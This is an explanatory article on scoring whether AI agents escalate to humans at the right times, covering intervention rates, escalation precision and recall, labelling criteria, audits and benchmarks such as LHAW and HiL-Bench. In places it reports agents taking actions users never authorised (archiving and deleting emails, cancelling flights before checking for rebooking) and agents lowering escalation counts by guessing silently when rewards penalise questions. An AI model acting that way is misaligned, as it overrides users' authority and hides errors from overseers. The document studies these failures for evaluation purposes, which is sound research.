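# Scoring whether AI agents escalate to humans at the right times

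## Why an intervention rate needs escalation precision and recall beside it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to read files, run code, fill in web forms or send messages. It uses the result of each step to choose the next. The agent should involve a human when the instructions leave out a detail that only the user knows, when the next action needs someone's permission, or when the case is too hard for the model. It escalates when it stops to ask a human a question, request approval or hand over the whole case. Scoring escalations means checking whether the agent turned to a human in the cases that called for it and went ahead alone in the rest.

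An agent that never escalates and one that always escalates are both easy to build, but neither is much use. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that the first spreads its errors at scale and the second saves nobody any work. It also notes that every tool call contains an escalation decision, since the agent is acting instead of asking. Most of these decisions leave no trace beyond the action itself. Human involvement does leave a trace, so the easiest figure for an operator to collect is the intervention rate, which is the share of cases or tasks in which a human became involved, whoever initiated it.

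An intervention rate can fall because the agent has improved or because it has stopped escalating cases that it should escalate. Telling these apart requires measuring escalation precision (the share of escalations that were needed) and escalation recall (the share of cases needing escalation that the agent escalated).

### Who starts an intervention

The intervention rate counts both escalations, which the agent starts, and interruptions, which a human starts. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) lists reasons people interrupt an agent that is browsing the web for them. Some step in because the agent keeps repeating an invalid action or misses a requirement, such as shoes under $100. Others take over early to prevent an irreversible mistake. Participants also said they often didn't state a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent act against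 it.

In the toothpaste case, a question at the right moment would have made the interruption unnecessary. Some of the uninvited interventions that operators log are likewise missed escalations, cases that needed a human but in which the agent went ahead alone, though many are not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down a sample of 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by cause. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, which an earlier question might sometimes have drawn out. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In smaller groups, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step by hand, or changed the requirements midway, and it is hard to see what the agent could have asked to prevent those interruptions.

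When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped because requests were vague or incomplete (13%), because credentials or access were missing (12%), and to get approval before an action (11%).

Software settings also cause human involvement. When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code by default required users to approve each action. These approval prompts come from the permission settings, not from the model's judgement of the case, so an intervention rate that includes them mostly measures the settings.

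Logs often don't show what an agent decided. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) note that in present enterprise software, an agent's decision to abstain may look the same as a timeout. Their *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording joint work between people and agents, records abstentions, escalations and human overrides as separate events. An operator whose logs don't separate these events can still compute an intervention rate, but can't score the agent's own decisions.

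### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Field data on these rates come mostly from coding agents. Anthropic's study counts interruptions by turn, which runs from a user's prompt until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. The share of sessions in which users let every action run without approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic explains both trends by suggesting that new users check each action beforehand and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks. Under either explanation, the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't mean that the agent got worse.

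Claude asked questions more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on minimal ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration (agreement between an agent's confidence and how often it is right). It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before it acts, may affect the count. The possibility of poorly timed or needless questions is a serious caveat, because an agent that asked at random, but more often on long tasks, would show the same increase.

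In independent data on the same product, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to log them. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. *SWE-chat* describes the low share of agent stops as surprising. Users also pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Together, interruptions and pushback followed about half of all prompts.

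Differences in the samples may explain part of the gap. The Stanford sample consists of early adopters of one logging tool, about 16% of its sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository, and it lacks sessions whose output the user threw away entirely. Differences in counting may explain some of the rest. Baumann and colleagues appear to count a stop only when the agent calls a dedicated question tool, which would miss a question that Claude wrote at the end of a reply. Anthropic instead had Claude classify stops from the surrounding session.

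Baumann and colleagues suggest that the contrast between 3% and 50% may mean agents are gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. They may well be right, but the two rates alone do not establish this. When a user reports that a feature is still broken after the agent declared it fixed, the agent failed to test its work, and a clarifying question beforehand would probably not have helped. To support the claim, someone would have to mark the turns in which a question was warranted.

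Published rates also use different units. Anthropic reports interruptions per turn and interventions per session. For customers who build their own agents on its models, it reports human involvement per tool call, which was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A session may contain dozens of turns, and a turn dozens of tool calls, so the same behaviour produces very different rates depending on the unit.

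### Precision, recall and the identity that ties them to the rate

Suppose someone marks which cases in a set needed a human, using a stated criterion. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it needed a human and whether the agent escalated it.

| | Agent escalated | Agent went ahead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Case needed a human | Needed escalation | Missed escalation |
| Case did not need a human | Unneeded escalation | Correctly handled alone |

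Precision is the number of needed escalations divided by all escalations (the left-hand column). Recall is the number of needed escalations divided by all cases that needed a human (the top row). An agent with low precision wastes people's time, and an agent with low recall leaves errors that a person might have caught. Some studies describe the same table using terms from medical testing. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), for example, reports sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of cases not needing a human that the agent handled alone. Its missed-escalation rate is one minus recall.

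The escalation rate follows from the same table. Let there be N cases, of which n need a human, and let the agent raise E escalations, of which H are needed. Precision is H ÷ E and recall is H ÷ n. Then H equals n × recall, and E equals H ÷ precision. Putting the first into the second and dividing by N gives

escalation rate = E ÷ N = (n ÷ N) × recall ÷ precision

or, in words, the share of cases needing escalation, times recall, divided by precision. The identity holds exactly for any agent that raises at least one needed escalation. If none of its escalations is needed, precision and recall are both zero, and the quotient of the two is undefined.

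An operator can't work out precision or recall from the intervention rate alone. Even if the operator also knows what share of cases need a human, the rate gives only the ratio of recall to precision. When the agent escalates exactly as many cases as need a human, precision and recall are equal, but they could both be 95% or both be 5%. In the Stanford data, for example, Claude Code asked a question in 3% of turns. If 3% of turns really called for a question, a perfect agent would produce that rate, but so would an agent that asked every question at the wrong time.

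The intervention rate limits how high an agent's precision and recall can be. An agent that escalates fewer cases than need a human cannot reach full recall, however good its judgement, and one that escalates more cannot reach full precision.

### Three agents on the same thousand cases

Take 1,000 cases, 200 of which need a human, and three agents that work through all of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
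|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations raised | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Needed escalations | 180 | 40 | 95 |
| Unneeded escalations | 20 | 160 | 5 |
| Missed escalations | 20 | 160 | 105 |
| Escalation rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Recall | 90% | 20% | 47.5% |

A and B have the same escalation rate, but B does no better than chance. A fifth of the cases need a human, so 200 cases drawn at random would include about 40 that do, and B's 200 escalations include 40. B's reviewers open 160 cases that didn't need them and never see 160 others that did. The identity holds for both agents, since 20% × 90% ÷ 90% and 20% × 20% ÷ 20% both equal 20%.

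Agent C's results are the more dangerous ones to misread. It halves the load on human reviewers, and almost all of its escalations are warranted. Someone who looked only at intervention rate and precision would choose C over A, but C misses 105 cases that needed escalation, compared with A's 20. Because C escalates only 10% of cases, its recall could not exceed 50%. Its recall is close to that limit, so C selects cases well but escalates far too few.

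Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, separates the agents less sharply than one might hope. A scores 96%, C 89% and B 68%. An agent that never escalated would score 80%, better than B, because 800 of the cases needed no escalation. Accuracy still captures some of what the escalation rate misses. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask for clarification, shows a similar gap in real systems, where methods with similar asking rates differ substantially in how accurately they judge when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models scenarios that came with a stated predictive accuracy. At the same stated accuracy, some models escalated far more than others, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model.

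Agents can also ask often but about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas, some of whom leave requirements unsaid. On its information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of task-persona combinations and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models and tasks, the agents asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Counting only the first group as correct would understate precision, because some simulated users ask to review an action before the agent takes it, and a question confirming a stated requirement is then what the user wanted. The 23% unrelated to any requirement are still hard to defend, and they can't be detected from the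 asking rates.

### What happens when the rate becomes the target

According to the identity, a team can lower its escalation rate in three ways. It can raise precision by cutting unneeded escalations, the result everyone hopes for. It can give the agent an easier workload, in which fewer cases need a human. Recall can also fall if the agent guesses silently, filling gaps in its instructions with plausible values and carrying on. A team that measures only the rate would count this guessing as an improvement.

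The example above shows how bad the trade can be. Going from agent A to agent C removes 100 escalations, 85 of which were needed, yet the intervention rate drops by half and precision rises slightly.

Human feedback also pushes agents toward fewer escalations. People see unneeded escalations and can complain about them, while a missed escalation looks in the log like a case the agent handled well until the error surfaces later or elsewhere. Training can create the same bias. If the reward has a deduction for every question but none for failing to ask a needed one, an agent can avoid all deductions by never asking, and it still gets the full task reward whenever it guesses correctly.

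Overconfidence can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) deals with systems in which a junior model can pass work up to a senior one. As the proportion of confidently wrong cases grew, accuracy and the escalation rate both fell, because misplaced confidence suppressed escalations that were needed. These escalations go to a stronger model rather than a person, but the mechanism does not depend on who receives the case. An operator watching only the escalation rate would have seen fewer requests for help and missed the drop in accuracy.

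A drop in interventions should therefore be reported with some measure of outcomes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The company reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same months. The higher success rate makes silent guessing a less likely explanation for the drop, but doesn't rule it out, because Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and a wrong assumption that nobody has noticed yet can pass for a success. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while Anthropic gives the intervention count as an average per session.

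A target of never missing a needed escalation can also fail, because an agent can meet it by escalating every case. On the workload above, that agent would reach 100% recall at 20% precision, with 800 of its 1,000 escalations unneeded.

### What operators still learn from the rate

The intervention rate is still needed because it measures human workload, which precision and recall do not. By the identity, an agent with 90% precision and 90% recall has an escalation rate equal to the share of cases that need a human. If that share is 2%, the agent sends 20 of every 1,000 cases to a person. If it is 50%, the agent sends 500. Precision and recall are the same in both deployments, but the second needs 25 times the staff.

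Workload matters more when one person supervises several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes users who start several tasks, follow them in separate threads and step in when an agent needs clarification, review or correction. So far this is common mainly inside OpenAI; outside users, in companies or on their own, run few agents at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) build a mathematical model in which the human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each question carries one penalty for the interruption when the agent sends it and another for the human's time when they answer it. Since all the agents share one queue, an unneeded escalation not only takes up the human's time but may also delay a question from another agent that only the human can answer.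 Wang and colleagues also describe the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staff are short.

People may also pay less attention as requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, so in this test human involvement in nearly every action gave very little protection. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated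 check, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline within a session is what one would expect if frequent requests make reviewers less attentive to the escalations that are needed.

Another practical advantage of the rate is that nobody has to label anything to compute it. Precision requires a judgement on each escalated case, though a person has already looked at those. Recall requires someone to examine cases the agent handled alone, usually a sample of them. In the example, 100 cases drawn at random from those that agent A did not escalate would contain two or three that had needed a human, compared with about twelve for C and twenty for B. Until an operator has done this checking, a sudden change in the rate is a reason to look further. Shahid and colleagues suggest monitoring how often agents abstain, since too many abstentions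 may point to missing tools, gaps in a knowledge base or unclear policies.

### Why precision does not carry over between workloads

Precision depends on the workload as well as on the agent. Agent A escalated 90% of the cases that needed a human and 2.5% of those that did not (20 of 800). Suppose it behaves in exactly the same way on a new set of 1,000 cases of which only 20 need a human. It then raises 18 needed escalations and about 25 unneeded ones, and its precision falls from 90% to about 42%. On a set in which half the cases need a human, the same behaviour gives a precision of 97%. In general, writing s for the share of cases that need a human and f for the share of the remaining cases that the agent escalates anyway,

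precision = s × recall ÷ (s × recall + (1 − s) × f)

As s shrinks, the unneeded escalations in the denominator come to dominate, however small f may be.

Benchmarks tend to include many cases that call for escalation so that there is enough to measure, which makes precision higher than it would be where such cases are rare. In the healthcare audit, 100 of the 320 test episodes required escalation. A controller that used indicators of the workflow's state reached a sensitivity between 0.76 and 0.88 and a specificity between 0.83 and 0.93 across five models. The best figures from each range, which may belong to different models, give a precision of about 85% on the benchmark. In a clinic where one case in a hundred required escalation, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 11%, or roughly eight unneeded escalations for every needed one.

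This arithmetic doesn't affect recall and specificity, because each is calculated from only one row of the table. They can still change when the kinds of cases change. For example, if an agent escalates reliably when a password is missing but hardly ever when two instructions subtly contradict each other, its recall will depend on how many of each case the workload contains.

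## What makes an escalation needed

Evaluators have to mark which cases needed a human before they can calculate precision or recall, and they use four criteria to do so. An escalation may count as needed because the agent would have been wrong on its own, because it lacked information that only a human had, because the action required someone's authority, or because going ahead was likely to have worse consequences than asking. An agent can have high recall under one criterion and low recall under another, so a score is hard to interpret unless the criterion is stated.

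### The four criteria

Under the error criterion, a case needed a human if the agent would have produced a wrong result on its own. Evaluators can apply this criterion wherever they can test results, for example by running a program's test suite. When the agent did escalate, they can't see what it would have done alone. In a benchmark, they can rerun the case without the option to escalate, but an operator can rarely do that with a live customer. The criterion covers every kind of failure, including those caused by lack of skill. It ignores whether the human would have done any better, which learning to defer takes into account.

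Under the information criterion, a case needed a human if the right result depended on a fact or preference that a human could supply and the agent could not find elsewhere. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) apply a version of this to software issues, where the missing detail may be an error message or the behaviour the user expected. Hiding such details cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They call a clarifying question answerable if only the full issue contains the answer, redundant if the shortened issue also contains it, and unanswerable if neither does. They trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions, and it matched the success rate achieved with GPT-5's questions while asking 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1. The full issue stands in for what the user knows, but a real user may know more or less. HiL-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents,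 includes necessity and sufficiency checks on the gaps it plants.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts a gap in a request only if the user has a preference about how it is filled; otherwise any reasonable assumption is acceptable. For example, a manager who asks about senior staff may mean senior by age, role or joining date, and may care a great deal which. In the paper's tests, telling GPT-5.4 to seek clarification whenever it detected ambiguity in general-knowledge questions reduced its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but increased repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83.

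Under the authority criterion, a case needed a human if the agent's next action went beyond what its user had authorised, however sure the agent was of the result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a good list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She has lost nothing important, but she never gave the agent permission to do this. For each task in their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues write down the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions fall outside the instruction, and they judge completion and authorisation separately. Emily's agent didn't have to ask her anything, because it could have left the mailbox alone. Under this criterion, escalation is therefore needed only when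 the agent is going to take the unauthorised action. The benchmark AppWorld-UL includes approval tasks that test this.

The cost criterion compares what the agent can expect to lose by going ahead with what a question costs. In its simplest form, a case needed a human if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent is wrong, L is the cost of the error and c is the cost of asking. The formula supposes that the human's answer removes the risk. If the agent has a 2% chance of making a $500 mistake, its expected loss is $10, and a question that costs $5 is worth asking. For a $50 mistake the expected loss is $1, and the same question is not. The ratio of L to c thus sets the threshold. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three costs of asking: the human's interrupted attention, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust that users lose when an agent asks too much. Nobody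 can read these off a log, so the cost criterion needs more assumptions than the others.

### Four cases on which the criteria disagree

| Case | Error | Information | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a detail and guesses it correctly | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Depends on the odds and stakes before the guess |
| The agent is certain and right, but has no permission | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed only if overstepping counts as a loss |
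| The answer is in a file the agent can open | Needed only if the agent would get it wrong | Not needed | Not needed | Usually not needed, since looking is cheap |
| The agent states an assumption and proceeds | Depends on whether the assumption is right | Needed if only the user knows | Not needed | Depends on whether the user can correct it in time |

An agent can guess a missing detail correctly without its report looking like a guess. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from queries to deep research agents, which search the web and the scholarly literature over many steps and write a long report. They then scored the reports against the original queries. One query was about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. Without the words about severity, the agent DR Tulu still discussed severe cases and got full marks.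 Another query asked about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Both shortened queries left out part of what the user meant, but only the tonsillectomy query needed a human under the error criterion.

The opposite problem arises when an agent is certain but lacks permission, because it can still score perfectly on results. Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 19.1% of 6,327 runs in which agents completed their tasks. Over a third of the violations they observed came from tasks in which the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. An evaluator using the error criterion would judge that those runs needed no escalation. Agents acted without authorisation in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and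 in 21.6% of the rest. The gap persisted after adjustment for model, reasoning effort, software and subject area, but the agents chose when to ask, so it doesn't prove that asking prevented the violations.

The information criterion and the error criterion give different results when an agent guesses wrong without opening a file that contains the answer. The agent needed a human under the error criterion, but under the information criterion it only needed to read the file. Evaluators don't always check whether the agent could have found the answer itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compare each question only with the text of the issue, so a question whose answer is in the code can pass as answerable.

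Wen and colleagues provide a useful classification that covers agents that state their assumptions. An agent is classed as Ask if it asks the user for clarification instead of answering. It is classed as Assume if it recognises that something is missing, states one or more assumptions and answers anyway. It is classed as Unaware if it answers without any sign of noticing the gap. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the categories, and it agreed closely with human annotators on 192 responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

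Agents seldom asked, even when Wen and colleagues had removed scope, technical terms and preferences together. GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, while DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch never exceeded 2%. "Unaware" was usually the largest category, covering 48% to 93% of runs. This label is based on the agent's behaviour, so the underlying model may be able to detect more than the agent shows. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but rarely act on this by default.

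Stating an assumption did not prevent a loss of quality. In three of the four ways of removing information, Assume runs lost more quality than Unaware runs. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may miss mild gaps that do little damage and notice serious ones. Still, a user who learns of a wrong assumption from a finished report has to run the research again.

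Whether Assume counts as an escalation can decide the score. On the fully stripped queries from one benchmark, DR Tulu asked in 1% of runs and stated an assumption in 51%. If every one of those queries needed a question, its escalation recall is 1% when only Ask counts and 52% when Assume counts as well. Assume is not strictly an escalation, because the agent continues without asking. It is better than silence only if the work can still be undone, because the user can then see what to correct. Rerunning the task fixes a wrong assumption about a report's scope, but a wrong assumption about which account to close may be noticed too late to fix. Reporting Assume separately avoids treating it as equivalent to either asking or silence.

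### Need in hindsight and need in foresight

An evaluator can judge whether an escalation was needed in hindsight, knowing how the case turned out, or in foresight, using only what the agent knew or could have found out before it acted. Suppose an agent has to choose among five customer lists, has no evidence of which one the user meant, and picks the right one. In hindsight it didn't need a human, but in foresight it did, since it had an 80% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the user mistypes an amount and the agent enters it. In hindsight, asking would have caught the mistake, but if nothing about the amount looked odd, the agent had no reason to ask.

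The error criterion is judged in hindsight and the cost criterion in foresight. Missing information and missing authority can be judged either way. For example, if a manager withdrew a permission that morning without telling the agent, the agent lacked authority in hindsight but not according to what it knew when it acted.

Labels assigned in hindsight can count an escalation as needed even when no agent with the same information could have known that. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being right in each of 100 cases, with nothing to distinguish them. It will get about ten wrong, and in hindsight those ten needed a human. To catch them all, the agent would have to escalate all 100, which gives a precision of about 10%. If it escalated fewer, its low recall would reflect a lack of evidence in the cases as much as poor judgement.

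Foresight labels have a different weakness, because someone has to decide what the agent could have known. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by building the reason to stop into the task. Each of its 263 pairs has a task the agent should carry out and a near-copy with one change that makes carrying it out wrong. In 166 pairs, the agent can spot the problem from the instruction or the list of tools. In the other 97, the agent can find it only during the work, for example when a document's metadata gives its version as 2024 but the official registry lists 2025. A label for a task like this one has to specify when the agent should stop, because the agent has no reason to stop until it has read both sources.

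What the agent could have known must also include what it could easily have checked. Liu and colleagues describe agents told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancel first, then discover that no suitable seat exists and report the problem to a user who now has no flight. Liu and colleagues count this late report as a failure because the agent has already taken the irreversible step. The agents did not know when they cancelled that rebooking would fail, but they could have searched for seats first. If scoring ignored what an agent could easily have checked, an agent could avoid ever needing a human by not checking.

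Judging the need for escalation in hindsight suits an operator who wants to know how much damage missed escalations did. Foresight is fairer for comparing agents and better for training them, because a reward based on a single outcome also reinforces lucky guesses. Repeating the same case several times brings the two judgments closer, because the share of runs that fail estimates the probability of failure.

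### Labelling by execution

LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) uses repeated runs in this way. Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI start with tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. They choose tasks on which current models succeed, or at least make good progress, when the instructions are complete.

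A language model then splits each instruction into pieces of information. It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on how much damage removing it would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover it (guessability). A file name that the agent could find by listing a folder gets a guessability of 0.5. The pipeline ranks pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability), which puts damaging, unguessable omissions first. For the released tasks, it deletes one or two pieces. The original instruction for one spreadsheet task specifies sky blue header cells and gives the exact colour code. The shortened version tells the agent to change the background colour but doesn't specify the new colour.

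These scores are a model's predictions. The label itself comes from running agents on the shortened task three times without anyone to ask, and recording which checkpoints each run passed:

- If every run fails, the variant is outcome-critical.
- If at least one run succeeds but the runs end in different states, it is divergent.
- If all runs succeed and end in the same state, it is benign.

A deletion can also leave a different but complete task. Without its age limits, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users, and an agent that returns everyone has followed the instruction. Every run then fails the original checks even though the instruction is complete. Pu and colleagues therefore use a language model to find variants where all runs reached the same answer and satisfied the instruction as written, and they discard those variants.

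The 285 released variants comprise 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign ones. Pu and colleagues selected them towards a target mix, so the proportions don't measure how often real instructions have serious gaps. If only outcome-critical variants need a question, 42% of the set does; if divergent variants need one too, the share rises to 75%. An agent's precision and recall can therefore change considerably depending on whether divergent variants count as needing a question. The runs alone aren't enough to decide this, because whether a failure in one run out of three justifies a question depends on how harmful the failure is and how burdensome the question is.

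Pu and colleagues measured the value of asking by giving agents a tool to question a simulated user who knew the deleted details. They also told the agents that the task might lack critical information, so the asking rates reflect a prompt that encouraged questions. The table gives the share of variants an agent solved in at least one of three runs, first without the user and then with the user.

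| Label | Claude Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 14% → 70% | 0% → 71% | 45% → 48% |
| Divergent | 73% → 77% | 100% → 100% | 88% → 85% |
| Benign | 90% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the gain is concentrated where we would expect if the labels identify need. However, the measure misses some of the value of asking on divergent variants, because an agent's score doesn't change when it goes from succeeding in one of three runs to succeeding in all three. Asking more also didn't bring a larger gain on MCP-Atlas. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. The gain per question was 0.07 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5.

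These labels do not hold for every agent. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 "outcome-critical" variants without asking anyone, although the label is supposed to mean that agents cannot succeed without the missing detail. Access to the user barely helped it. GPT-5.2 solved none of these variants alone and all of the divergent and benign ones, which is the pattern one would expect if its own runs had supplied the labels. GPT-5.2 would usually need to ask about the outcome-critical variants, but many of the same questions from Sonnet 4.5 would be unneeded under the error criterion. An evaluator who used the published labels would still count Sonnet 4.5's silence as missed escalations. The labels will also become outdated, because a stronger agent may infer details that no current agent can.

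Three runs is also a small sample. An agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about 34% of the time, so a task that it can sometimes solve alone may be labelled outcome-critical. An agent with an 80% chance succeeds three times in a row about half the time, which may make the task look benign.

On TheAgentCompany, a run may fail for reasons largely unrelated to the missing detail. Few models finish these tasks, so Pu and colleagues accepted partial progress as enough to include a task. Opus 4.5 solved 54% of the tasks behind the outcome-critical variants when it had complete instructions, 7% when details were deleted, and 20% when details were deleted but it had access to the simulated user. It must have failed some of those variants because the work was too hard. Under the error criterion, the agent needed a human in those cases, but no answer about the instructions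 would have let it succeed.

### Auditing the cases an agent kept

Operators can't delete details from real requests and see what happens, and missed escalations leave no record. Some come to light when humans step in on their own initiative. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studies Alibaba's customer service in a field experiment. An algorithm there escalates chats that exceed the AI system's abilities or in which the customer seems frustrated, and human workers can also step in before it does. Counting these early interventions gives an unreliable measure of misses, because the algorithm might have escalated the same chats a minute later and the count excludes misses that nobody noticed. Estimating recall therefore requires a random sample of the cases that were never escalated.

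Take agent A from the earlier example, which raised 180 needed escalations and left 800 cases unescalated. The operator doesn't know how many of the 800 needed a human, so an auditor examines 100 of them at random and finds 3 that did. If the same share holds for the rest, there are

3 ÷ 100 × 800 = 24 missed escalations

and recall is 180 ÷ (180 + 24), or about 0.88. The true figure for agent A was 0.90, so the estimate is good. The operator can't know that, however. With 3 misses in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of misses runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That is between 5 and 68 missed escalations among the 800, and recall could be anywhere from about 0.97 down to 0.73. (The calculation treats the 800 cases as a very large pool, which makes the interval slightly too wide.)

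An audit of this size can distinguish agent A from agent C, whose recall was 47.5%, but it can't distinguish an agent that misses 20% of needed escalations from one that misses 5%. If an audit of 400 cases found 12 misses, the recall estimate would still be 0.88, and its interval would narrow to about 0.81 to 0.94. Even if an audit of 100 cases found no misses, the interval for the share of cases that are misses would extend to 3.6%, or 29 missed escalations, which would put recall at 0.86.

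An operator can learn more from the same number of audits by checking risky cases at a higher rate, as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose 200 of the 800 cases involved an irreversible action, and the auditor checks 50 of these and 50 of the others. If the auditor finds five misses in the risky sample and one in the other, the estimate is 20 misses among the 200 risky cases and 12 among the remaining 600, for a total of 32. Pooling the samples as 6 misses in 100 would give 48, which is too high because risky cases make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the workload.

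The auditor's mistakes matter too, because misses are rare. If the auditor wrongly marks 2% of sound cases as having needed a human, a sample with three real misses and 97 sound cases will produce about two false misses, and the audit will overestimate the number of misses by about two-thirds. The same problem affects automated auditors. When Zhang and colleagues compared their model's judgements of authorisation with a person's, the two agreed on 97 of 100 runs. That agreement is good, but the three disagreements are as many as the real misses in this audit.

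*SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs, includes an automated escalation check for customer service. One step uses the whole conversation to decide whether escalation was warranted, and another uses only the agent's last reply to decide whether the agent connected the customer with a human. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts, but giving the customer a phone number does not. Separating the two judgements prevents the agent's decision from being used as evidence that it was right.

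The evidence an auditor needs depends on the criterion. Unauthorised actions are often the easiest to find, since the auditor can compare the log of actions with the permissions in force. Errors may take weeks to surface, so an audit on the day of the work will miss some. Missing preferences are the hardest to find, because the auditor doesn't know what the user wanted either and may have to ask. For a foresight label, the auditor should judge the case before learning how it ended, or a bad outcome will make the warning signs look clearer than they were.

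## Ask-F1 and what HiL-Bench found about coding agents

Evaluators who build a benchmark can plant gaps in the tasks, so they know where each one is and don't have to search for missed escalations as an auditor must. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) did this for coding agents in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* Their benchmark has 300 tasks with 1,131 planted gaps, which they call blockers, and a simulated human whom the agent can ask about them while it works. They score the questions with Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking.

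### Planting the blockers

Half the tasks come from the code-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and half from BIRD, in which an agent turns English questions into SQL database queries. Elfeki and colleagues chose tasks that leading models could solve with full information. Trained annotators then rewrote the instructions, and often the code, the database or the notes on business rules, so that three to five essential pieces of information were missing or unclear.

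Missing values make up 42% of the blockers. One SQL task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit for "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that users define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question that asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

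The annotators kept a blocker only if it met seven criteria. It had to be plausible in real work, fit the existing task, and be serious enough to make the result wrong. It also needed a single exact answer that the agent could not find in its environment, guess within its step limit, or deduce from the answer to another blocker. They excluded gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080. HiL-Bench thus applies the information criterion strictly and leaves out the many everyday gaps that an agent could reasonably fill with a stated assumption.

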